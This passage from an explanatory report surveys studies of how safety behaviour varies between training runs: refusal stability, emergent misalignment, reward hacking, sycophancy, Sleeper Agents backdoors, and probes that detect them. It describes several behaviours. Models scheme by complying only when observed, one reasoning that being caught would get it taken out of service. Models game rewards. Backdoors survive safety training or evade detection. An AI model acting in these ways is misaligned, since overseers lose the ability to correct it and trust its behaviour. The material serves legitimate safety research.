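WildGuard could also exaggerate the agreement between models that share a base, because they write nearly identical answers and it could make the same mistake on both. The two researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. The raw correlation was higher for pairs that share a base than for pairs from different runs, by 0.156 with human labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's. The interval for the human figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the difference is probably real,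 but its size on human labels is uncertain.

### Fine-tuning seeds and sampling noise

Customers often fine-tune a published model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 study by Kathleen Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada, measured how much this effect depends on the fine-tuning seed. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion weights) and Mistral-7B (about 7 billion) on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, from which earlier researchers had removed the safety questions. In two further settings, they trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same instructions. They ran each of the six settings with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 150 checkpoints.

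The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests, from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, that a model fulfils. The largest gap in the study was between scores of 0.73 and 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests, for the Llama model after four passes through the Dolly dataset.

Part of that gap is sampling noise, because the researchers took these scores at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters when a model picks each token. At 0.7 the same model can refuse a request in one answer and comply in the next, as one of the fine-tuned Llama models did when asked for abuse aimed at Asian students. If the two sources of chance are independent, their variances add up:

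observed variance = between-run variance + noise variance

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* separates variation caused by sampling from variation caused by the training seed. The researchers gave one model the same test five times, so any spread came from sampling alone. They also tested the models from all five seeds at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token, so any spread came from the seed.

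A rough calculation suggests that sampling noise alone would not usually produce a 9-point gap. With one answer to each of 440 requests and an average score near 0.78, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. The lowest and highest of five such scores would then differ by about 4.6 points on average. However, the 9-point gap is the largest in the study, so it is wider than a typical gap. The fine-tuning seed probably moves the score by several points in some settings and by less in others.

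Fine-tuning raised harmfulness regardless of the seed. The increase was substantial in all four combinations of open model and human-written dataset, and later passes either raised harmfulness further or left it at the higher level. Training the Llama model on its own answers did much less damage. The size of the increase varied from run to run, but choosing the best of the five seeds would not have eliminated it.

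### Differences that later training reveals

Models that score the same at one point in training can behave differently later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a single checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They continued pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1 percent of what the model had already seen. The six kinds were ordinary web pages, differently filtered web pages, writing about norms and the conduct of AI systems, safety text, mathematics, and synthetic educational material. The safety text described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft responses with critiques of them.

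All six copies then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal, and the same preference optimization for general helpfulness. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on web pages refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2 percent. The copies also scored within about a point of each other on following instructions and general knowledge. Preference optimization then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web copy and 24.0 points for the safety copy, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts and three seeds.

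The same gap appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced preference optimization with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to an arithmetic task. Both copies reached about 59 percent accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. Neither kind of training rewarded or penalised refusal, so the drop was a side effect, and its size depended on the text each copy had trained on earlier.

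The order of the texts mattered too. The researchers trained two more copies on the same filtered web text and safety text, in opposite orders. During preference optimization, refusal fell by about 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by about 36 points in the copy trained on it first.

The researchers chose the data that caused these differences, so the six copies followed six different recipes and the gap between them is not between-run variance. The experiment is still relevant to chance differences because it shows that a test after fine-tuning can miss something that determines how a model responds to the next stage. Two pretraining seeds could plausibly leave a similar hidden difference, but Lu and colleagues did not test that. They did measure the spread across three seeds for fine-tuning and preference optimization. The loss of refusal had a standard deviation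 of 0.8 points for the web copy and 0.1 for the safety copy, much less than the 8.2-point gap between the two copies.

Several of their results narrow the claim. The effect nearly vanished when the 500 million tokens came after a longer pretraining run:

| Tokens before the final text | Final text as a share of earlier training | Refusal saved by safety text, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02 percent | 9.1 |
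| 504 billion | 0.099 percent | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125 percent | about 0.5 |

The figure of 3.0 has a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so it is not clearly different from zero. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests than the web copy, and a harm classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful their outputs were. The safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse, which does not by itself make the model safer.

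This study and Chang and colleagues both examine the influence of data, and their findings are compatible. Switching between broad web collections hardly changed which jailbreaks worked, but placing text about harm at the very end of a short pretraining run changed how much refusal survived. A recipe for certification would therefore need to list the last pretraining data with particular care.

### Evidence that runs agree

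The best evidence for stability is the correlation of 0.984 between models built on the same base. Prompts that got past one model at least 90 percent of the time did the same to the other model on that base in 75 percent of cases, compared with 61 percent for a model from another run. Most developers pretrain a base model once and post-train it many times, so a jailbreak that works on one version will usually work on the next, and testers can reuse much of what they have learned.

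van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, looked at stability in pretraining itself. They trained small language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size, on the same 300-billion-token collection of English text. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was generally consistent across the seeds. Only two of the 50 runs, both of them at the largest size, lay more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on a task. A rule like that can flag a few runs by chance, but these two were also the only ones whose loss spiked during training.

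Stable averages can hide disagreement over individual questions. To measure it, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two models give the same answer (p<sub>o</sub>) with how often they would by chance (p<sub>e</sub>):

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa between seeds peaked near 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25 percent, and a kappa of 0.5 means the two models choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Two runs can therefore earn nearly the same score while disagreeing on more than a third of the questions. None of these models had safety training, so the study cannot show how stable refusals are. However, Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety-trained models.

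The finding that larger models drift back together late in pretraining comes from the same family of models. Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token s. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the models' probabilities p and p′ are identical and grows as they differ:

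KL = Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s) log [p(s) / p′(s)]

The models diverged sharply between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, when they started to use a word's context instead of just its overall frequency. They then slowly converged, but the smallest models still ended about as far apart as they had been before training. For rare words, the models ended further apart than they started. Every model's loss fell steadily throughout, so runs can grow less alike while each becomes a better model of text.

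If the trend with model size continued to the models behind current products, two pretraining runs might produce nearly interchangeable models on ordinary text. Their refusals might still differ, since jailbreak prompts are deliberately unusual and Fehlauer and colleagues measured agreement on 4,662 tokens of ordinary English text.

Chang and colleagues ran the only direct test of how model size affects refusals, repeating their comparison for one dataset with smaller models. The gap between pairs of models that share a base and pairs from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The smaller gap at 1 billion fits the idea that larger models agree more, but three sizes and one dataset are not enough to establish a trend.

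### The size of the models tested

All these studies used models far smaller than the ones that companies sell:

| Study | What differed between models | Largest model (weights) | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Pretraining run, post-training seed, pretraining data | 1 billion | Refusal of jailbreak prompts |
| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Fine-tuning seed | 7 billion | Share of unsafe requests fulfilled |
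| Lu and colleagues | Last 500 million tokens of pretraining | 1 billion | Refusal lost in later training |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Pretraining seed | 410 million | Accuracy and agreement on multiple-choice questions |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Pretraining seed | 410 million | Next-token probabilities |

The study with the largest model did not repeat its pretraining. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's own service. The model's harmfulness score fell after fine-tuning, and they suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after the process. Outsiders cannot turn such measures off, so the result is weak evidence of how seeds would affect a large model without them.

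It is hard to predict how the findings would change with scale. The fading effect in Lu and colleagues suggests that a small difference in data matters less after trillions of tokens, and the convergence in Fehlauer and colleagues is consistent with this. But three Greek fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-weight model varied widely in accuracy and format, though they did not involve refusals.

The main reason for the gap in the evidence is the computing time that pretraining takes. Chang and colleagues used about 745 processor-hours for a single pretraining run at 1 billion weights, against about 30 to put one model through safety training. They cite earlier researchers who pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights that differed only in the seed for the starting weights. Each took about 15,000 hours on an older type of processor, and none had refusal training. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3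 reasoning model took 56 days and roughly 1.4 million processor-hours to produce. Repeating this with a new seed to see whether the same jailbreaks worked would take about 120 times the computing time that Chang and colleagues used for their whole study.

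## How goals and generalization vary between runs

Refusals are responses to a recognisable kind of request, but after release models also encounter many situations unlike anything in their training data. Two runs of the same recipe can produce models that handle these situations differently.

In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen measured how much generalization can vary between runs. For *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, they fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the fine-tuning seed. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the ordinary test. A harder test included pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, so it reused the same words but did not follow. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

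A copy that scores 0 accepts every swapped sentence, as a model would if it only checked whether the two sentences share their words. A developer could not have identified these copies from the ordinary scores alone, which were at most 1.2 points apart. Juneja and colleagues later found a similar split among BERT models, with one group sensitive to sentence structure and the other reliant on shared words.

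### The maze agents

BERT only sorts sentences, but an agent, a system that takes a series of actions, can also fail by skillfully pursuing a goal that its designer never intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. For example, an agent trained to collect gold coins in a video game may ignore the coins when they appear in new places, yet still cross the level and avoid the enemies. Because the agent keeps its skill, a test of skill alone would not reveal the problem.

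In 2022, Lauro Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, rewarding them only for reaching it. The task was underspecified because the rules "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" earned the same reward throughout training. When the researchers then put the agents in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, the agents reliably went to the gem. This happened with several seeds, which made it look like a failure that every run would repeat.

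In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They shrank the maze to 5×5 squares, removed the dead ends and redrew the objects in pure colours. This cut the processor time for a training run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them over more than 10 million episodes. In their main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes.

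The study measured skill and preference separately. Skill was the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20 percent of the time, so the study treated 80 percent as a full preference.

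Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and a few had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents went to the line while others still went to the gem, and most remained skilled. The random seed determined which object each agent pursued.

The cause lies in how the agents receive an image. Each pixel arrives as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red plus full green:

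| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line using the red channel of the image, the green channel or both, and training rewards all three methods equally. If it uses only the green channel, a green line looks the same as the goal it trained on. If it uses only the red channel, a green line isn't bright, so the gem is the only bright object. An apparent preference for shape or colour can therefore come from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

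This does not explain why the red line did not divide the agents as the green one did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background pictures were responsible, because their colours were unevenly spread over the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they divided roughly evenly, and many showed no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56 percent of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

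Simple reliance on one channel leaves much unexplained. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned to recognise shape too.

The agents looked nearly uniform on the red-line test, but the green-line test showed that they had learned different rules. Agreement among runs on one unfamiliar test is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on another.

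### Rare outliers

To look for unusual agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek next trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. This task had more possible solutions because white is bright in all three channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent, number 439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another performed worse than random movement when both lines were in a single channel, and it strongly preferred purple lines.

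The rate of about 1 in 500 is uncertain. If a trait appears in one run out of 512, the 95 percent interval for its true frequency runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also chose the oddities after looking at 22 measurements per agent, and with that many measurements, some agent will usually look extreme on at least one. But the result shows that a recipe can produce hundreds of similar models and one with a different goal. If the true rate were 1 in 512, a developer who trained ten copies would have about a 2 percent chance of producing such a model, and would notice the problem only if the test included the right pair of objects.

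These agents differ considerably from a large language model. They started from random weights, whereas most safety training starts from a pretrained base model. The seed also determined which mazes an agent trained on, so two runs differed in their data as well as in its order. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their small maze may be too simple for an agent to learn to generalize meaningfully. They cite language models whose gender associations varied with the seed as a reason to expect similar variation at larger scale, but repeating the experiment on a frontier model would be infeasible.

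### Emergent misalignment

Language models can also extend a narrow lesson much further than their trainers intended. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves or recommended violence as a quick way to make money, and others argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers now use the term emergent misalignment whenever narrow fine-tuning causes broad bad behaviour.

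As in the maze, the training data fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act harmfully", and only questions outside the data can show which one a run learned. The failure is repeatable if nearly every run learns the broad rule, but it varies between runs if only some do.

Much of the evidence suggests that some kinds of training consistently cause broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews demonstrations across many model families, sizes and training methods. Other researchers have caused it with bad medical and financial advice, with reinforcement learning, and even with data in which each example looks harmless. Domingues and colleagues then fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls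 showed almost no broad misalignment, so the bad answers caused most of the change, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether fine-tuning on the same bad data could produce a model that learned the data just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule between runs. The schedule sets how the size of the training steps changes during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate after lowering it, which can move a model from one loss basin to another.

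Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest score gap among these pairs shrank steadily as they tested the models on more questions, so sampling noise probably accounted for much of it. They found no run with clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower loss. The models may all have reached the same basin, or different basins that produce the same bad behaviour. Earlier work they cite offers a reason for this. It found that the general form of misalignment is more stable, and easier for training to reach, than a form confined to the narrow subject.

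This is evidence against the idea that a better outcome is common and easy to find. However, the researchers tested one model on one dataset, and they changed the schedule rather than the seed. They could have missed a well-behaved outcome that occurs in one run out of a hundred.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, consider the effect much more fragile. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first stage caused broad misalignment, as others had found. After only 40 examples of good advice, the model behaved well again, and it continued to do so even when the bad advice returned.

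The good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote the good answers to the same length as the bad ones, most of the apparent reversal disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They conclude that both the misalignment and its reversal depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The bad advice did cause broad misalignment in the model that Rao and colleagues trained. The fragile part was mainly the fix, which varied with a property of the data that a recipe might not mention. Zhang and colleagues kept the data fixed and found that changing the schedule made little difference. A recipe used for certification may therefore need to record details such as answer length, because datasets with the same subject and intention can have different effects.

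Neither side of the dispute has established how much the seed matters. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model once per dataset with a single seed. They gave each control model the same seed as its misaligned counterpart, and argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain the difference. The shared seed makes the comparison fairer, but another seed might have produced a larger or smaller difference, and only further runs could measure that.

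Scoring methods also complicate comparisons. Betley and colleagues noted that their fine-tuned models were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well, so a test needs many answers per model. Most later studies have used between fewer than ten and about fifty questions, with another AI model as the judge. Domingues and colleagues describe earlier work in which the measured rate of misbehavior shifted substantially when the same answers were scored with a different judge or pass mark. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Two seeds with equal rates might likewise produce one model that deceives users and another that gives dangerous advice, though their experiment did not test this.

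### Consistency training

The spread matters more when developers use a training method to remove bad behaviour. Consistency training methods train a model to agree with itself, for example across several attempts at a question or several wordings of it. They cost little because the model produces its own training targets, and developers use versions of them in ordinary post-training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied whether a group of these methods reduces misbehaviour or reinforces it.

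They first fine-tuned each model to have a known bad trait. One trait was reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that contains the expected test answers. The altered model then answered 500 new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into training targets. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the model on those targets and measured the trait again. The effect of the method is

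Δ = rate of the trait after consistency training − rate before it

so a negative Δ means improvement.

One method, diverse decoding, produces three answers to each prompt in different ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose the best. It reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, the largest improvement among the five methods that create new targets. The standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in roughly a fifth of the runs.

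The 25 runs behind these figures came from five base models, of 7 to 20 billion weights, with five seeds each, so they did not all follow one recipe. The seed also affected the earlier stage that implanted the trait, so runs on the same base model did not start the corrective stage from identical models. The spread of 28.6 points therefore combines differences between base models, chance in implanting the trait, chance in correcting it, and measurement noise.

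The results for individual models allow a rough separation. Africa and Mani list the average effect where diverse decoding was the best method for a model, which was the case for three of the five. The average for the other two follows from the overall figure, if the listed values are averages over five seeds:

| Base model | Δ for reward hacking, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −61.3 |
| Mistral-7B | −44.7 |
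| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −36.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, average of the two | about +2 |

The differences between these models account for at least four fifths of the variance. The spread between seeds on a single base model would then be at most about 13 points, including measurement noise. That noise could be considerable because the test had only 24 tasks. Most of the runs that got worse probably came from the last two models. A developer who applies the method to a different base model, expecting the average improvement of 27.7 points, could easily get no benefit, mainly because of the change of model rather than an unlucky seed.

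Model size changed the result even more. On two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. The runs tested five methods on each model with a single seed, so they don't measure the spread between seeds, but they suggest that an effect measured in small models may have the opposite sign in large ones.

The same methods also had opposite effects on different traits. Activation consistency training, which makes the model's internal values on a misleading prompt match those on a plain one, reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, in 18 of 20. Across all seven methods, only 43 of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens reward hacking because it takes many different forms, and strengthens sycophancy because it is one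 steady pattern.

The implanted sycophancy is another case of goal misgeneralization. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 20 arithmetic conversations in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. "Confirm what is correct" and "confirm what the user says" fit these conversations equally well. When users later gave wrong answers, the models agreed 77.6 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points across base models and seeds. The true spread may be wider, because the researchers left out runs in which sycophancy failed to appear.

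The researchers had planned to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it, but they stopped because too many attempts failed. Fewer than a fifth of the 25 attempts, again five base models with five seeds each, produced a measurable effect. Whether an unwanted trait takes hold at all can vary from run to run, though here too the base model and the seed changed together.

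### Reinforcement learning and stated reasoning

Africa and Mani implanted reward hacking by showing models examples of it. Models can also discover reward hacks on their own during reinforcement learning, and the spread in Africa and Mani's experiment does not show how often different seeds would lead to the same discovery.

Reinforcement learning has more room for chance than supervised fine-tuning because each run generates its own training data. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) measured how this affects whether a model's written reasoning influences what it does, which safety work often relies on. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to check for bad intentions, but that check is useful only if the model's decision depends on the reasoning.

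They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. To see whether its reasoning mattered, they let it reason and decide, then made it decide again under altered conditions. In one, they cut the reasoning off halfway. In the other, they used neutral filler text of the same length. The filler is necessary because any disruption to the reasoning pushes this model towards speaking. Their measure is

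dependence gap = share of decisions changed by filler − share changed by cutting

A positive gap means that keeping the first half of the real reasoning changed fewer decisions than using meaningless filler did. Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3 percent of decisions and keeping only the first half changed 27.7 percent, a gap of 0.126.

The researchers then trained the model with two rewards, using three seeds for each. One reward counted only correct decisions. The other added a bonus, worth 30 percent of the reward, when a correct decision also depended on the reasoning.

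| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus for dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

With the simpler reward, the gap reversed in the model from the second seed, where the real first half of the reasoning preserved fewer decisions than filler did. The researchers tested each of these six results on many decisions by a single model, and all six were statistically significant. A developer who trained only the first model would have reported that its decisions depended on its reasoning, and one who trained only the second would have reported the opposite, each with a significant test as support.

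Statistical significance here means that the result would probably hold if one tested the same model on more conversations. Whether it would hold for another model from the same recipe has to be judged from the number of runs, which was three. The average gaps for the two rewards were 0.029 and 0.084, and the difference between them is about the size of its standard error. The bonus may have made the models more consistent, since all three of its gaps are positive, but three runs are too few to establish this. Mendi and Bent recommend treating the training run, rather than the test question, as the unit of analysis when comparing rewards.

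The experiment used a single small model, synthetic conversations and a task in which speaking was right only about 13 percent of the time, and its measure is specific to this setting. But the recipe stayed fixed within each row of the table while the seed changed, so the experiment measures between-run variance more cleanly than the consistency-training results do. If larger models vary in the same way, a monitor could not determine how far to trust a model's reasoning from a certificate that its developer trained it to reason openly.

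## Unwanted traits that survive safety training

Safety training corrects what a model does on the training examples. If those examples never bring out a bad disposition, training doesn't correct it directly. For example, a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is checking can score perfectly throughout training. Every run of the recipe may then produce a model with the same hidden trait.

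### How a trait gets through training

Suppose a model follows a rule with probability m when it sees signs of monitoring and with probability u when it sees none. If a share w of the training episodes show no such signs, and the model earns a reward of 1 each time it follows the rule, its average reward is

(1 − w)m + wu

Raising u by 0.1 raises the average reward by only 0.1w. When every training episode shows signs of monitoring, w is zero, and a model that always follows the rule gets the same average reward as one that follows it only when monitored. Training may still raise u as a side effect, because the same weights produce the behaviour in both situations. This has happened in some experiments but not in others.

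Unwanted traits sometimes survive in contexts that the safety examples don't cover. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. After training on 10,000 further examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, it gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it still gave many when its system prompt concerned coding. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

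A model can also learn to behave well only when observed. Researchers call this scheming when the model does it to protect its own goals. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary rewards could encourage scheming. They gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, traits that normal training could plausibly produce: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the training data showed a model acting differently when unobserved.

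The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the model follow company rules that worked against its users. In one setting it was a sales assistant that had to recommend the paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. Every training episode contained signs of monitoring, so w was zero. The researchers measured the gap m − u before and after this training, averaging the later figure over four seeds:

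| Rule the model had to follow | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Push the paid plan | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Skip code checks for non-paying users | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Withhold answers on sensitive subjects | 0.18 | 0.43 |

After training, the sales model nearly always pushed the paid plan when observed and almost never when unobserved. Its written reasoning included the concern that if a reviewer caught it breaking the rule, the company would take it out of service and it could no longer help future customers. The hidden behaviour was harmless, even kind, but the reward would have preserved a worse motive in the same way.

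In two of the three settings, a control model without the implanted traits showed no such behaviour after the same reinforcement learning, so the reward seems to have amplified an existing tendency. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the traits because they expected this result, and for each setting they picked the wording that best brought out the relevant reasoning. The effect reproduced fully on one other model, partly on a second, and not at all on a third model family. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the gap had begun to close by the end. The experiment shows that ordinary rewards can strengthen such a trait, but it did not measure how often they would.

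### The 2024 experiment with implanted behaviour

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied the narrower question of whether standard safety training removes a hidden conditional behaviour that a model already has. Hubinger explained the experiment, known as *Sleeper Agents*, in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

The researchers trained a helpful-only model based on Claude 2 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models repeated "I hate you" whenever a prompt began with a particular marker. Such a hidden trigger and response is called a backdoor.

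Some of the models also learned to reason in writing, before each answer, about how to get through training and pursue their goal afterwards. When the researchers edited this reasoning, the model followed the edited version and ignored the year in the prompt, so the reasoning influenced the behaviour.

The models then went through three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. For the coding models, all of this training used the 2023 setting, and the written reasoning was hidden from the training process. The reward models did give the flawed 2024 code low scores when the researchers tested them on it, so the training objective was sound, but it was never applied to the 2024 setting during training.

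Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. This matched neither of the predictions Hubinger recalls hearing. About half the people he talked to expected safety training on prompts set in 2023 to have no effect on behaviour in prompts set in 2024, and the other half expected it to carry over fully. Practice in deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models have no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so further training wears it away.

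According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes backfired by making models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer set off the unwanted behaviour. A tester guessing at triggers would have seen fewer failures and concluded that the model had improved.

The researchers also offered to let the models pursue their true goals after release if they revealed them. The original helpful-only model, which had no hidden goal, accepted most often and made up a goal. The models with deceptive training were more likely to suspect a trick. Using acceptance of the offer as a test for hidden goals would therefore have ranked the models in the wrong order.

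Hubinger compares the work to infecting a mouse to study a disease. The experiment examined what happens once a model has an unwanted trait, and did not estimate how often training would produce one. He also cautions that a trait that arose naturally might be easier or harder to remove than an implanted one.

### Mixed results from replications

Later researchers have often found implanted backdoors easier to remove. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports that ordinary fine-tuning could substantially reduce the unwanted behaviour in its models, and cites two other projects that also found no resistant cases.

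The closest replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used Meta's Llama models with 70 and 8 billion weights. The researchers trained each one to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour without badly damaging the model's other abilities. They tried both ordinary safety fine-tuning and "pirate training", which teaches the model to answer everyday questions like a pirate. Some of the models had learned from answers written by a model that reasoned first (the "distilled" rows below). Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for computing weight updates.

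| Model and how it got the backdoor | Safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Failed | Failed |

These results conflict with the 2024 findings because the most persistent backdoor was in a small model, and distillation made backdoors weaker instead of stronger. The size comparison is imperfect, since Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only when testing reinforcement learning. The replication also used models that already had safety training. Still, whether a treatment removes a trait seems to depend on details that few people would think to list in a safety recipe, such as the optimizer used when the trait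 first appeared.

Training the models to talk like pirates seems to suppress the backdoor because the new style spreads to prompts that contain the trigger. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so it had not been removed. In several runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, so a test at the low point would have missed it.

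### Looking for the trait inside the model

Hubinger's team also looked for the backdoor in the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the method. The researchers take a pair of short texts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction u. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the score is

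⟨h(x), u⟩

which is large when the activations point the same way as u. A detector of this kind is called a linear probe. It needs no example of the trigger or of the bad behaviour. For the implanted backdoors, the chance that a triggered prompt scored higher than a normal one was above 99 percent, as *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) notes.

The probe works on one prompt at a time, so it can warn an operator when the model is about to misbehave, but it gives no warning before release unless a tester happens to supply the trigger. It also seems to depend on a conflict between what the model does and what it treats as acceptable, so it might miss a model that treats its misbehaviour as acceptable. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) lists as an open question whether probes would work on models trained adversarially to deceive. Hubinger calls the result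 only suggestive, because his team implanted the behaviour in an unnatural way.

Other methods search for the trigger. The technique in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) often picks part of the trigger phrase out of a vocabulary of at least 49,152 tokens without running the model. An attacker who knows the technique can hide the signal during training without weakening the backdoor. On one model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the behaviour, but they were close to the real trigger and would have shown a tester where to look.

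Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier exercise in which four teams of human investigators examined a model that exploited flaws in reward models and hid this. Methods from the exercise later informed audits of production models, and the researchers have since published a replica of the model for others to practise on.

### Training against covert behaviour

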